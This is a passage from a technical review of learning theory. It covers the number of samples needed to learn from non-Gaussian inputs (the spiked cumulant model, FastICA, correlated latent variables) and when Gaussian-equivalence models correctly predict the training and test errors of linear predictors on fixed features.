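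In simulations of phase retrieval with a spiked covariance in *Spectral Gradient Descent Mitigates Anisotropy-Driven Misalignment* (2026), the alignment of plain gradient descent with the target first fell and then rose towards 1. Alignment improved much faster, and without a marked initial fall, under spectral gradient descent, which gives all the directions in each update the same size.

### Mean, covariance or shape

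The shifted and spiked inputs in these results are exactly Gaussian, so only their mean or covariance can make the target easy. The cause is less clear for biased bits, which are neither isotropic nor Gaussian. Replacing the bits with Gaussian coordinates that have the same mean and variance doesn't change the expansion of x₁x₂x₃, and its linear coefficient is still b²√(1 − b²). So the parity is easy because of the non-zero mean, not because the bits take only two values.

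This also suggests that the benefit of a shift carries over to other product distributions. If θ* is delocalized and μ doesn't shrink as d grows, a shifted He_3 target has a linear signal of order 1, while the non-Gaussian correction is of order 1/√d. Nobody seems to have proved this for SGD.

The replacement test gives a different answer when the labels depend on something that Gaussian inputs lack. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) studies inputs in which only the phases of the Fourier components carry the information, so a Gaussian with the same covariance would contain none of it. The covariance still determines how fast a network learns from the phases. With isotropic covariance, online SGD needs more than about N³ samples, where N is the input dimension. If the variance of the Fourier components falls off as a power of the frequency, as in natural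 images, the number needed can be nearly proportional to N.

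## How much data does it take to learn from the non-Gaussian part of the inputs?

If the labels depend only on the non-Gaussian part of the inputs, a theory that replaces the inputs with Gaussian ones of the same mean and covariance predicts that no network can learn the labels, however many samples it gets. Networks do learn such labels. *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently* (Székely, Bardone and colleagues, 2023) studies how much data they need, using inputs that are Gaussian in every direction but one.

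### The spiked cumulant model

Let θ* be a hidden unit vector, z a standard Gaussian vector and ν a fair coin flip worth +1 or −1. The learner never observes ν, which makes it a latent variable. Each input is

x = S(√β ν θ* + z),

where β ≥ 0 sets the strength of the signal. The matrix S divides the component along θ* by √(1+β) and leaves the perpendicular components alone. Those components are therefore independent standard Gaussians, and the projection onto θ* is

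θ*·x = (√β ν + ζ)/√(1+β), with ζ a standard Gaussian.

The component of the input along θ* has mean zero and variance (β + 1)/(1 + β) = 1, and it is independent of the perpendicular components. So the inputs have mean zero and identity covariance, like standard Gaussian inputs. Without S, the variance along θ* would be 1 + β, and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of largest variance, would recover θ* from about d samples.

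Only the shape of the distribution of the inputs projected onto θ* distinguishes θ* from other directions. For β = 10, this distribution has two narrow bumps centred at ±0.95, each with a standard deviation of 0.30, and values near zero are about 45 times rarer than under a standard Gaussian. The projection onto a direction with overlap m has excess kurtosis κ4m⁴, where κ4 is the excess kurtosis along θ*. At a random start with d = 1,000, this excess kurtosis is about one millionth of κ4.

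Gheissari and Jagannath's universality theorem doesn't apply here, even if θ* is delocalized, because the coordinates of x are not independent. They are uncorrelated and individually almost Gaussian, but their weak dependence adds up along θ*.

Székely and colleagues turn this into a classification task. Half of the inputs come from the spiked model and have label +1, and the other half are standard Gaussian vectors with label −1. Fitting a Gaussian to each class would give the same distribution for both.

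### Rewriting the average as a Gaussian one

The Hermite expansion of the loss relied on Gaussian inputs. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, recover it by using the likelihood ratio ℓ, which is the density of the true inputs divided by the standard Gaussian density. The two distributions differ only along θ*, so ℓ depends only on θ*·x. For any function G,

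E[G(θ·x)] = E₀[G(θ·x) ℓ(θ*·x)],

where E₀ is the average over standard Gaussian inputs. The right-hand side has the same form as the average of student times teacher in a single-index model, with ℓ as the teacher's link. Write G_k = E₀[G(z)He_k(z)], and ℓ_k for the same coefficient of ℓ. Terms of different degree don't interact, so

E[G(θ·x)] = Σ_k G_k ℓ_k m^k/k!.

By the definition of the likelihood ratio, ℓ_k is the average of He_k(θ*·x) over the true inputs. This gives the first few coefficients directly:

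- ℓ₁ is the mean of θ*·x, which is 0.
- ℓ₂ is its variance minus 1, which is also 0.
- ℓ₃ is 0 because the distribution is symmetric.
- ℓ₄ is E[(θ*·x)⁴] − 6 + 3, which is the excess kurtosis κ4.

The fourth moment is (β² + 6β + 3)/(1+β)², so

ℓ₄ = κ4 = −2β²/(1+β)².

This is −1.65 for β = 10 and approaches −2, the value for a bare coin flip, as β grows. If G₄ is not zero, the first term of the series that depends on m is therefore G₄ℓ₄m⁴/24, so the information exponent is 4 and the pull towards θ* is of size m³. A skewed latent variable would make ℓ₃ non-zero, which would lower the exponent to 3 if G has a degree-3 part.

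For the classification task, the average of the label times the student's output is ½E₀[(ℓ(θ*·x) − 1)G(θ·x)], where G is now the student's activation, so the exponent is again 4. As with parities, transforming the labels can't lower the exponent, because the labels take only two values.

Ricci and colleagues require ℓ to have a finite average square under the Gaussian, which excludes latent variables with heavy tails, such as Laplace variables. But their simulations with a Laplace latent variable showed the same overall behavior. A direct calculation suggests why. We can write θ·x = m(θ*·x) + √(1−m²)w, where w is a standard Gaussian independent of θ*·x. Averaging He_k(θ·x) over w alone gives m^k He_k(θ*·x), so for a polynomial G the series needs only finite moments, which Laplace variables have.

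The other limit is more serious, because both calculations require the inputs to be Gaussian in all the remaining directions. If the coordinates are coin flips, each of the d axes is a non-Gaussian direction, so the loss can't be written as a series in a single overlap.

### The limits on detection

Telling spiked inputs from Gaussian ones is easier than finding θ*, so any minimum number of samples needed for detection also applies to learning θ*. Székely and colleagues proved that no test can reliably distinguish the two kinds of input with far fewer than d samples when the entries of θ* are random signs divided by √d. A test with unlimited computing power can try every possible θ*, and in their simulations, a search over all 2^d sign vectors began to succeed at about d samples. Ricci and colleagues cite a proof by Auddy and Yuan that on the order of d samples are necessary and sufficient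 for estimating θ*.

At d = 1,000 such a search would have to try 2^1000 vectors. Efficient methods seem to need about d² samples, which we can expect from the covariance of the products xᵢxⱼ. Each input has about d²/2 of these products, and the combination of them that equals (θ*·x)² has variance 2 for Gaussian inputs and 2 + κ4 for spiked ones, which is 0.35 at β = 10. So θ* shows up as an unusual direction in the covariance matrix of the products. Finding one such direction in D dimensions takes about D samples, and here D is about d²/2.

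Székely and colleagues prove a matching limit for low-degree tests, which compute a polynomial of the whole data set whose degree grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of samples. Such a polynomial separates spiked inputs from Gaussian ones if its averages under the two are far apart relative to its standard deviation. No such polynomial does this with far fewer than d² samples, but one of degree four in each input does with far more. Their bounds also indicate that the number of samples needed grows as d²/κ4², so β = 1 needs about 11 times as many as β = 10.

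Extending the d² limit to all polynomial-time algorithms relies on the low-degree conjecture, which says that when low-degree tests fail on sufficiently symmetric and noisy data, every efficient algorithm fails. The conjecture is false in its standard form. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) refuted a version of it, and *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) constructed random graphs in which every small set of edges is exactly uniform, yet a fast algorithm recognises the graphs even after noise is added. The algorithm uses an algebraic structure borrowed from error-correcting codes. Nothing similar is known for the spiked cumulant model, and Mao's result gives no faster method for it. The d² limit is still a theorem about low-degree tests, but the evidence that it applies to other algorithms is now weaker.

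Finding a hidden non-Gaussian direction takes more samples when more of the moments along it match a Gaussian's. *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025) reports from earlier work that low-degree tests and statistical query algorithms need at least about d^(M/2) samples when the first M moments match. The paper proves a weaker bound, about d^(M/4), for tests that accept whenever a low-degree polynomial exceeds a chosen threshold. This bound can't be improved in general, since for some distributions such a test succeeds with about that many samples. In the spiked cumulant model only three moments match, so the bound is below d and doesn't rule out a threshold test that needs fewer than d² samples.

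### Two-layer networks and random features

Székely and colleagues compared two ways of training a two-layer ReLU network with 5d hidden units on the classification task at β = 10. The first trained both layers with SGD. The second, called random features, kept the first-layer weights at their random starting values and fitted only the output weights. Neither method solved the task with a number of samples proportional to d. With a number proportional to d², the fully trained network solved it and some of its hidden units aligned with θ*, while random features stayed at chance.

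Random features fail because they need about d^k samples to learn roughly the degree-k part of a target. The lowest-degree part of this target has degree 4, so by this rule they would need about d^4 samples. On an easier version of the task, with a Gaussian latent variable and unwhitened inputs, the trained network needed about d samples and random features needed about d^2.

No theorem explains why these networks succeeded with d² samples. The theory gives d³ samples for a single unit trained by online SGD, but the networks were wide and trained on a fixed set of examples.

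The gap between the two methods also appears when the inputs don't have one special direction. Székely and colleagues generated one-dimensional images by drawing a smooth Gaussian signal and passing each pixel through a steep, saturating function, which creates sharp edges. They trained networks to distinguish these images from Gaussian signals with the same mean and covariance. With d = 20 pixels, a network whose first-layer weights barely changed during training failed even with 20,000 samples, while a network that learned its features succeeded with far fewer.

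### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA), which is older than this model, also looks for a direction without labels. It seeks the direction θ in which the whitened inputs look least Gaussian by maximising or minimising the average of a contrast function G(s), where s = θ·x and G(s) is, for example, −e^(−s²/2), log cosh(s) or s⁴ − 3. On patches of photographs, ICA finds small, oriented edge detectors. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, learn similar filters in their first layer. Ricci and colleagues tracked three such networks during training and found that the excess kurtosis of the first-layer projections rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, as the edge detectors formed.

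The most widely used ICA algorithm is FastICA, which repeats the update

θ ← E[x G′(θ·x)] − E[G″(θ·x)] θ

and rescales θ to length one, with both averages taken over the data. On exactly Gaussian inputs the two terms cancel, because E[xG′(θ·x)] = E[G″(θ·x)]θ. On spiked inputs, what remains is approximately

(G₄κ4/6) m³ θ*.

This is tiny at a random start, but rescaling compensates, so with unlimited data a single step takes θ from a random direction almost exactly to θ*, up to sign. Without the second term, the overlap with θ* would stay near 1/√d.

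With n samples, the update also contains a random error of length about √(d/n). The signal is about d^(−3/2), so it exceeds the error only when n is larger than about d⁴. Ricci and colleagues proved that order d⁴ samples are enough to find θ* in one step, and that with n between d³ and d⁴ the overlap after one step is at most of order √(n/d⁴). In simulations with d = 50 and β = 15, FastICA used a fresh batch at each step. The overlap stayed at its starting level with batches of 2,500 samples (d²), while FastICA found θ* within a few steps with batches of 6.25 million (d⁴). It was slower and less reliable with batches of about 270,000.

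The theorem covers only the first step, and FastICA needs fewer than d⁴ samples if it can take several steps. By the same calculation, a step on a fresh batch of n samples turns an overlap m into about m³√(n/d), ignoring constants. The overlap grows if m² > √(d/n), which holds at a random start once n exceeds d³. When d is large, a few steps with somewhat more than d³ samples each should therefore be enough, which fits the intermediate simulation.

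Ben Arous and colleagues' general theorem doesn't require Gaussian inputs, so it applies to online SGD on the same loss. About d³(log d)² samples are enough, and at least on the order of d³ are necessary.

Smoothing the loss can reduce this to about d², but only if the contrast function has the same information exponent as the loss. The contrasts −e^(−s²/2) and log cosh(s) have a degree-2 Hermite term. On whitened inputs ℓ₂ = 0, so this term adds noise but contributes nothing to the pull, and smoothing damps degree-2 noise much less than degree-4 noise. Smoothed SGD therefore still needs about d³ samples with these contrasts, but about d² with G = He_4. In a simulation with d = 40, smoothed SGD with He_4 found θ* in the quadratic regime, while plain SGD with −e^(−s²/2) did not.

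Ricci and colleagues treat He_4 as equivalent to the classical kurtosis contrast s⁴ − 3. The two have the same average on whitened inputs, but they differ on individual examples, which are what SGD uses. The degree-2 Hermite coefficient of s⁴ is 12 rather than zero, so their theorem gives no speed-up for s⁴ − 3. Choosing He_4 also requires knowing that the fourth cumulant is the first non-zero one.

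At d = 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, the counts for the spiked cumulant model are:

| Method | Samples | At d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | d | 1,000 |
| Best low-degree test | d² | 1 million |
| Smoothed online SGD, contrast He_4 | d² | 1 million |
| Online SGD, or smoothed SGD with a standard contrast | d³ | 1 billion |
| FastICA in one step | d⁴ | 1 trillion |

### Patches of photographs

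Ricci and colleagues then centred and whitened patches cut from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and ran FastICA on them. With n = 2d patches, the loss on fresh patches stayed close to its starting value. With n = 2d² it clearly fell from the first steps, although the spiked cumulant model predicts that FastICA makes no progress with only that many samples.

They tested two explanations and rejected both. The first was that projections of images are skewed, which would lower the exponent to 3, but the standard contrast functions can't use skewness because they are even. They confirmed this with a latent variable that equals 0 with probability 1/2, −1 with probability 1/3 and 2 with probability 1/6, so that κ3 = 1 and κ4 = 0, and FastICA found nothing. The second was that projections of images are heavy-tailed, but with a Laplace latent variable FastICA needed about the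 number of samples given by the theorem, though the results varied more between runs.

Their preferred explanation is that images are very non-Gaussian. They measured the fourth moment of image patches along edge detectors found by FastICA and divided it by the fourth moment along random directions. This ratio is 2 for a Laplace variable. For images it approached a larger value as the patches grew, but it converged slowly, so the estimate is uncertain.

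In the model, FastICA with several steps needs about d³/κ4² samples. For patches of 20 × 20 pixels, d = 400, so 2d² = 320,000 samples would be enough only if κ4 were at least about 14, ignoring constants. A ratio of 2 corresponds to κ4 = 3 if random projections are Gaussian. Strong non-Gaussianity may therefore be only part of the answer. Photographs also have many non-Gaussian directions, while the model has only one. Finding any one of the directions in photographs lowers the loss.

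### Latent variables that depend on each other

Real inputs differ from the spiked cumulant model in another way, since they have structure in their covariance as well. In *Sliding Down the Stairs*, Bardone and Goldt (2024) add a second direction p, perpendicular to θ*, along which the inputs have extra variance:

x = √β_p λ p + S(√β ν θ* + z),

where λ is a standard Gaussian latent variable. The labels again separate these inputs from standard Gaussian ones. If λ and ν are independent, online SGD finds p with about d(log d)² samples, and θ* still takes at least d³, as long as the step size is below order 1/d. If λ and ν are positively correlated, about d(log d)² samples are enough for both directions.

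The reason is an extra term in the loss. Let mₚ = θ·p. Near the start, when the student maximises the average of label times output,

dmₚ/dt ≈ 2a mₚ + b m

dm/dt ≈ b mₚ + 4c m³,

where a and c are positive constants and b is positive only if λ and ν are positively correlated. With b = 0 and d = 1,000, the pull towards θ* is of order m³, or 0.00003. With b > 0 it is of order mₚ, or 0.03, and it grows as the student finds p.

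Bardone and Goldt's proof assumes that m and mₚ start with the same sign, which is true for half of all random starts. This condition may not be necessary, because the linear part of the equations has one growing solution, in which m and mₚ have the same sign, and almost every start has a component along that solution. Starting with opposite signs should therefore only delay learning.

The correlation also adds a term proportional to pθ*ᵀ + θ*pᵀ to the covariance. In Bardone and Goldt's experiment, with β_p = 5, β = 10 and ν equal to the sign of λ, the direction of largest variance has an overlap of 0.29 with θ*, so Gaussian inputs with the same covariance would also reveal part of θ*. To see whether the network used more than the mean and covariance, they trained 512 ReLU units at d = 128 and also tested them on Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. The two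 test errors separated after about 10,000 steps with correlated latents, and after more than a million with independent latents. So the covariance moved some units toward θ* early, which let them use the fourth cumulant much sooner.

The speed-up doesn't require θ* to appear in the covariance. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues, 2026) studies latents that are dependent but uncorrelated. In its main example, λ is a standard Gaussian, and ν is +√2 when |λ| is larger than 0.67 and −√2 otherwise. Then E[λν] = 0, but E[λ²ν] is positive. The covariance depends on p but not on θ*, so PCA can't find θ* with any amount of data.

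They train an autoencoder with one hidden unit, which tries to reconstruct x as θσ(θ·x), where σ is the activation function. Once the unit begins to learn p, the dependence between the latents pulls it towards θ* with a strength proportional to mₚ². They prove that, for suitable activations, gradient flow on the population loss learns both p and θ* in a time of order log d, and they estimate that online SGD needs about d log d samples. When E[λ²ν] ≠ 0, ReLU and GELU units learn both directions, regardless of the other details of the latent distribution. The odd symmetry of a tanh unit removes the mₚ² term, so for some latent distributions, including the main example, it learns only p. A linear autoencoder reaches a lower reconstruction error on new data than any of these units, even though it does not learn θ* at all.

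The leap complexity from the Gaussian theory organises these results, if we treat the likelihood ratio as the target:

| Latent variables | Direction visible in the covariance | First term containing θ* | Samples for online SGD, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | p | He_4(θ*·x) | d³ |
| Uncorrelated, E[λ²ν] ≠ 0 | p | He_2(p·x) He_1(θ*·x) | d (estimate) |
| Positively correlated | p and θ* | He_1(p·x) He_1(θ*·x) | d |

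In the last two rows, the degree in the new direction is only 1 once the student knows p.

Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, prove similar rates for diffusion models, which learn to generate data by removing noise from it. Their denoiser, which has one hidden unit and is trained without labels, needs at least about d³ samples to find θ* when the latents are independent, and about d, up to logarithmic factors, when they are positively correlated.

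These rates require rescaling θ to length one after every step. Without rescaling, both the length of θ and its overlap with θ* shrink towards zero with several common activations, and even with the activation that would give the best possible denoiser. In the paper's experiments, a wide two-layer ReLU network trained with Adam, a standard variant of SGD, escaped this collapse, while a narrow one did not.

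Independent latents are a poor model of photographs. A network trained on them goes through long plateaus before it uses the higher cumulants, whereas Bardone and Goldt found no plateau when they trained the same network on CIFAR-10. Correlated latents reproduce the smooth learning curve seen on CIFAR-10, though other kinds of structure might too. Bardone and colleagues add that diffusion models begin to use the non-Gaussian structure of images sooner than even a requirement of d² samples would predict. They suspect the gap arises because the simplest version of their model isolates the higher-order statistics from everything else in the data.

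## Does a Gaussian model predict the final test error?

The sample counts so far measure how long online SGD must search for θ*. Many methods skip this search by fixing the features in advance and fitting only a linear predictor on them. Examples are random features, kernel methods, and pretrained networks in which only the last layer is trained. With a convex loss and a penalty on large weights, exactly one set of weights is best, so the path of training doesn't matter. The question is then whether Gaussian features would give the same final training and test errors.

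### Replacing features by Gaussian vectors

Write φ(x) for the p features of an input and β for the weights of the linear predictor β·φ(x). Training on n examples finds the β̂ that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, β·φ(xᵢ)) + (λ/2)|β|².

The label y depends on a signal f(x), such as θ*·x, and on independent noise. In *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) replace each pair (f(x), φ(x)) by a Gaussian vector with the same mean and covariance, and fit β again. They say Gaussian equivalence holds if the resulting changes in the training and test errors tend to zero as n, p and d grow.

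If the label is a function of He_2(θ*·x), we could use either He_2(θ*·x) or θ*·x as the signal. When n and p are proportional to d, only θ*·x works, because He_2(θ*·x) is not Gaussian.

For random features, φⱼ(x) = σ(wⱼ·x), where the wⱼ are random vectors of length about 1. When n and p are proportional to d, the Gaussian replacement for φⱼ(x) is

μ₀ + μ₁ wⱼ·x + μ₂ zⱼ,

where the zⱼ are independent standard Gaussians. For a ReLU activation, μ₀ = 0.40, μ₁ = 0.50 and μ₂ = 0.30. The non-linear part of each feature acts as noise, so the predictor can only learn the part of the target that is linear in x. If the target is He_3(θ*·x), for example, the labels are uncorrelated with all of these features, and ridge regression (squared loss with the penalty above) does no better than predicting zero. This fits the rule that random features need about d^k samples to learn a degree-k part.

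### What is proved

Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues proved a central limit theorem for β·φ(x) when the weights β are fixed in advance. The theorem does not cover the fitted weights β̂, which depend on the training examples. Training on the true features also gives a different β̂ than training on the Gaussian ones.

Hu and Lu (2020) proved that a Gaussian model predicts the test error for random features in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*. They assume Gaussian inputs, Gaussian wⱼ, labels that depend on one projection of the input, a smooth convex loss, and n and p proportional to d. They also require an odd activation, like tanh, but attribute this restriction to their method of proof. In their simulations with ReLU features, 200 input dimensions and 600 examples, the errors were already very close to those of the Gaussian model.

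Hu and Lu handle the training error first and then derive the test error from it. In the Gaussian model, the test error depends only on the variance of the prediction and its covariance with θ*·x. The proof adds a small multiple τ of the variance to the training objective. Because β̂ minimizes the original objective, the minimum rises by τ times the variance at β̂, to first order. If the minimum has the same limit for both kinds of features at every small τ, its slope at τ = 0, which is the variance, also has the same limit. The same argument applies to the covariance. It requires the limit to be differentiable at τ = 0, which Hu and Lu assume.

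Saeed and Montanari (2022), in *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization*, do not require convexity and allow many other features, including those of neural tangent models, which are linear approximations to two-layer networks around their starting weights. The number of features is again proportional to n, and the loss may depend on any fixed number of projections. Their main condition is that the minimisation stays inside a "domain of Gaussianity", a set of weight vectors β for which β·φ(x) is close to Gaussian. The minimum training error then depends only on the mean and covariance of the features. Extending this result to the test error requires further conditions.

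Two of their examples show how universality fails outside such a set. In one, the features are independent random signs (±1) and the loss is zero when β·x = ±1. The weight vector (1, 0, …, 0) has zero training error, but with Gaussian features and enough examples, no weight vector has training error close to zero. In the other, each x has a single non-zero coordinate, equal to ±√p, in a random position. If the entries of β can only be ±1/√p, then |β·x| is always 1, while for Gaussian features its average is 0.80. All the allowed weight vectors are delocalized, so delocalization guarantees Gaussian projections only when the coordinates are independent or nearly so.

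Data with several classes often need a separate Gaussian for each class. Dandi, Stephan and colleagues proved in *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models* (2023) that a mixture of Gaussians with the same class means and covariances gives the same errors as the original data, provided that β·x is close to Gaussian within each class. They also trained a generative network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, and passed the images it generated through random tanh features. The errors of logistic and ridge regression on these features agreed with those for a mixture of ten matching Gaussians. The condition on β·x involves the fitted weights, so we can't verify it from the data distribution alone.

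### Swapping one example at a time

The proof by Hu and Lu resembles the proof for online SGD with product inputs, which replaced one coordinate at a time with a Gaussian. Random features depend on one another, so Hu and Lu replace the whole feature vector of one training example at a time, and after n replacements all the examples are Gaussian.

Consider one replacement. The training problems before and after it differ in a single example, so Hu and Lu compare both with the problem that leaves this example out. Let β₋ be the best weights for that problem, and let t = β₋·φ be their prediction for the missing example. Putting the example back raises the minimum of the summed loss by approximately

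M(t, y) = min over a of [ ℓ(y, a) + (a − t)²/(2γ) ].

The minimising value of a is the new prediction for the example. The second term is the penalty for moving the weights away from β₋, and γ measures how easily they move. The value of γ is almost the same for every example.

So the two problems differ only in the average of M, which is taken over true features in one and Gaussian features in the other. Since β₋ does not depend on the missing example, the central limit theorem applies to t, as long as no entry of β₋ is too large. Proving this bound on the entries is one of the harder steps. Each replacement then changes the average training error by at most about p^(−3/2), up to logarithms, so all n replacements together change it by at most about p^(−1/2).

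Leaving the example out is essential because β̂ is fitted to yᵢ, which generally makes the final prediction β̂·φ(xᵢ) on a training example non-Gaussian, even with Gaussian features. In simulations of logistic regression by Hu and Lu, these predictions were visibly non-Gaussian, and more so when the penalty was weaker.

Saeed and Montanari gradually change all the examples together, using features sin(t)X + cos(t)G, where X contains the true features and G the Gaussian ones, and bound the resulting change in the minimum. They can't follow the minimiser from one problem to the next because it can jump without convexity.

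### Why squared loss is the most robust

For the squared loss ℓ = ½(y − a)², the formula for M becomes

M(t, y) = (t − y)²/(2(1 + γ)).

The average of this depends only on the means and covariances of t and y, so replacing an example leaves the training error almost unchanged even if t is far from Gaussian. The test error also depends only on means and covariances if we measure it by squared loss too.

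The argument still requires γ to be nearly the same for every example. This condition fails when the lengths of the feature vectors vary a lot, as in a mixture of wide and narrow Gaussians. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (Mai and Liao, 2025) cites a proof by El Karoui that the error of ridge regression then depends on how the lengths are distributed.

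### Classes that are not Gaussian

Mai and Liao study two classes, labelled y = ±1, with inputs

x = Σₖ (y sₖ + eₖ) vₖ,

where the eₖ are independent noise variables with mean zero and variance one, and the vₖ are fixed vectors. Only a few of the factors are informative, meaning that sₖ > 0. For ridge-regularised classifiers with n proportional to p, they proved that the Gaussian mixture with the same class means and covariances predicts the training and test error correctly if and only if the noise in the informative factors is Gaussian. The noise in the other factors can have any distribution with a bounded fourth moment.

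In one of their settings, the vₖ are perpendicular unit vectors, and the only informative factor has s = √2 and noise e that is ±1 with equal probability. This factor equals 2.41 or 0.41 for one class and −2.41 or −0.41 for the other, so its sign always gives the correct label. With Gaussian noise, even the best classifier would be wrong 7.9 per cent of the time.

Suppose we fit a linear classifier with squared loss and a negligible penalty. Solving their equations for this case, the prediction for a new input behaves like

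0.67y + 0.47e + σG, with σ² = 1/(3(n/p − 1)),

where G is a standard Gaussian. The three coefficients are the same whether e is a coin flip or Gaussian. The classification errors are not:

| Examples per dimension, n/p | Error predicted by the Gaussian mixture | Actual error with the coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.2% | 15.9% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 7.8% |
| 30 | 8.4% | 1.7% |

When e and y have opposite signs, the signal's size is only 0.67 − 0.47 = 0.20, so the classifier often gets these inputs wrong until σ falls below 0.2. The Gaussian model underestimates the test error when there are few examples and greatly overestimates it when there are many.

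Squared loss produces the same classifier as it would on the matching Gaussian data, so it can't exploit the shape of the noise, but other losses can. In an experiment with p = 200 and n = 800, where one informative factor had coin-flip noise, logistic loss was more accurate than squared loss, even with the best penalty for squared loss. Logistic loss had no advantage on the matching Gaussian mixture, which agrees with earlier proofs that squared loss is optimal there. Assuming a Gaussian mixture can therefore lead to choosing the wrong loss.

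### Three kinds of universality

Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, separate three statements that earlier papers often all call universality:

- Performance universality means that the error is the same as with Gaussian data of the same mean and covariance.
- Score universality means that the prediction β̂·x for a new input is approximately Gaussian.
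- Minimizer universality means that the fitted weights β̂, which are random because the training set is random, are approximately Gaussian.

Their central formula is

β̂·x ≈ μ*·x + α*G,

where μ* is the average of β̂ over training sets, α* is the size of its random fluctuations and G is an independent standard Gaussian. The fluctuations are spread over many directions, so their contribution is Gaussian. The score is therefore Gaussian exactly when μ*·x is. The two-class example above has this form, with μ* pointing along the informative factor.

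A Gaussian model can predict the test error correctly even when the scores are clearly not Gaussian. This happened in one simulation with squared loss, where the input coordinates were independent and had two-peaked distributions. When the loss also included some absolute error, the model's prediction was wrong.

The formula is less firmly established than the theorems above because it assumes minimizer universality, and the equations for μ* and α* rely on a conjectured extension of a comparison theorem for Gaussian matrices. The simulations support the formula, but the one just described used only 30 dimensions and 50 examples.

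### A failure with Gaussian inputs

The Gaussian model can also fail when the inputs are exactly Gaussian. Wen and colleagues found such a failure when the number of random features and the number of examples are both proportional to d² instead of d. If the target depends on a single projection of the input, the Gaussian model gives the wrong test error whenever the training loss or the test loss is not quadratic.

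Their simplest example uses all the quadratic features of x, namely the products xᵢxⱼ for i < j and the terms (xᵢ² − 1)/√2. A linear predictor on these features has the form

(xᵀBx − tr B)/√2

for a symmetric matrix B. If b₁, b₂, … are the eigenvalues of B and gᵢ is the projection of x onto the i-th eigenvector, this equals

Σᵢ bᵢ (gᵢ² − 1)/√2.

The gᵢ are independent standard Gaussians, so this is a sum of independent terms, and the central limit theorem applies if no eigenvalue dominates. When the squared eigenvalues sum to 1, the excess kurtosis is 12 Σᵢ bᵢ⁴. If all the eigenvalues are ±1/√d, this is 12/d, or 0.012 at d = 1,000. If B = θ*θ*ᵀ, the only non-zero eigenvalue is 1 and the excess kurtosis is 12. The eigenvalues matter here in the same way that the entries of θ did for product inputs.

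Now let the label be (v² − 1)/√2 with v = θ*·x, so that B = θ*θ*ᵀ fits it perfectly. Wen and colleagues show that ridge regression finds a multiple α of this matrix plus a remainder whose eigenvalues are all small. The prediction for a new input is therefore approximately

α(v² − 1)/√2 + τG,

where τ is the size of the remainder. The Gaussian model has αG₁ + τG instead, where the Gaussian variable G₁ is also the label.

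Since v² follows a chi-squared distribution, the first term never falls below −0.71α and has a long upper tail. Its distribution does not become Gaussian as d grows.

Both models have the same squared test error, (1 − α)² + τ², but they can differ in how often the prediction has the wrong sign. When α = τ, the Gaussian model gives 25 per cent, while the correct figure is about 29 per cent.

The chi-squared term disappears when p is proportional to d. The covariances between the p random features and (v² − 1)/√2 form a vector of length about √(3p)/d, times a constant that depends on the activation. At d = 1,000, √(3p)/d is 0.05 for p = d and 1.7 for p = d². So the predictor can learn the quadratic term with about d² features but not with about d.

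### The conditional Gaussian model

To repair the prediction, Wen and colleagues keep v as it is and make everything else Gaussian. For the quadratic features, the new model leaves the feature (v² − 1)/√2 unchanged and replaces the features in all perpendicular directions by independent Gaussians. For random features, φⱼ(x) becomes

μ₀ + μ₁(wⱼ·θ*)v + μ₂(wⱼ·θ*)²(v² − 1)/√2 + a Gaussian term,

where μ₂ is now the degree-2 Hermite coefficient of the activation. The Gaussian terms are independent of v but correlated across features. If the target depends on k directions, the model has k(k+1)/2 non-Gaussian components, one for each quadratic polynomial in those directions. It is still easy to analyse, because for fixed values of the k projections everything else is Gaussian.

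They proved that this model gives the correct limits of the training and test errors. The proof swaps examples in two rounds. The first round makes the features' parts of degree 3 and above Gaussian, and the second does the same for the remaining quadratic part.

The theorem has restrictive conditions. The activation must be a polynomial whose linear coefficient shrinks slowly as d grows, which the paper describes as a technical assumption. For classification, the labels must contain some noise, and the result for the test error requires extra curvature in the loss.

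The paper's simulations, some with ReLU features, suggest that the conditional model works more widely. With d = 50 and 1,125 examples, it accurately predicted how many random features it takes to fit every training label, but the ordinary Gaussian model did not.

The two models coincide when the label depends on x only through a few polynomials whose values are nearly Gaussian, such as a quadratic with many small eigenvalues. All the Hermite terms within each polynomial must have the same degree, which must be at least 2. Such a polynomial is nearly Gaussian exactly when its excess kurtosis is close to zero, which is easy to check. With about d³ or more examples, the conditional model would also have to keep higher-degree polynomials of v, a case Wen and colleagues leave to a follow-up paper.

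### Networks that learn their features

All of these theorems assume that the feature map is fixed before β is fitted. The results for random features also assume that the first-layer weights are random and independent of the target. Training the first layer violates both assumptions.

In phase retrieval, the Gaussian model is accurate for random features but can fail once the first layer is trained. With n and p proportional to d, it correctly predicts that ridge regression on random features learns nothing about (θ*·x)². A network that trains its first layer can find θ* with about d log d samples. Once one of its ReLU units aligns with θ*, that unit outputs max(0, θ*·x), which is zero for half of all inputs. If the last layer relies on this unit, the prediction isn't Gaussian, and the signal is in the non-linear part of the feature, which the Gaussian model treats as noise.

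Even if we keep the target directions exact, as in the conditional model, treating the rest of the first-layer weights as random is not quite right. *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (Demir and Doğan, 2026) shows this for a network with both layers trained by online SGD on Gaussian inputs. Training gives structure to the part of each unit's weight vector that is perpendicular to all the target directions, because the updates to different units are correlated through the label. This part contains no information about the target, and a common simplification treats it as isotropic noise.

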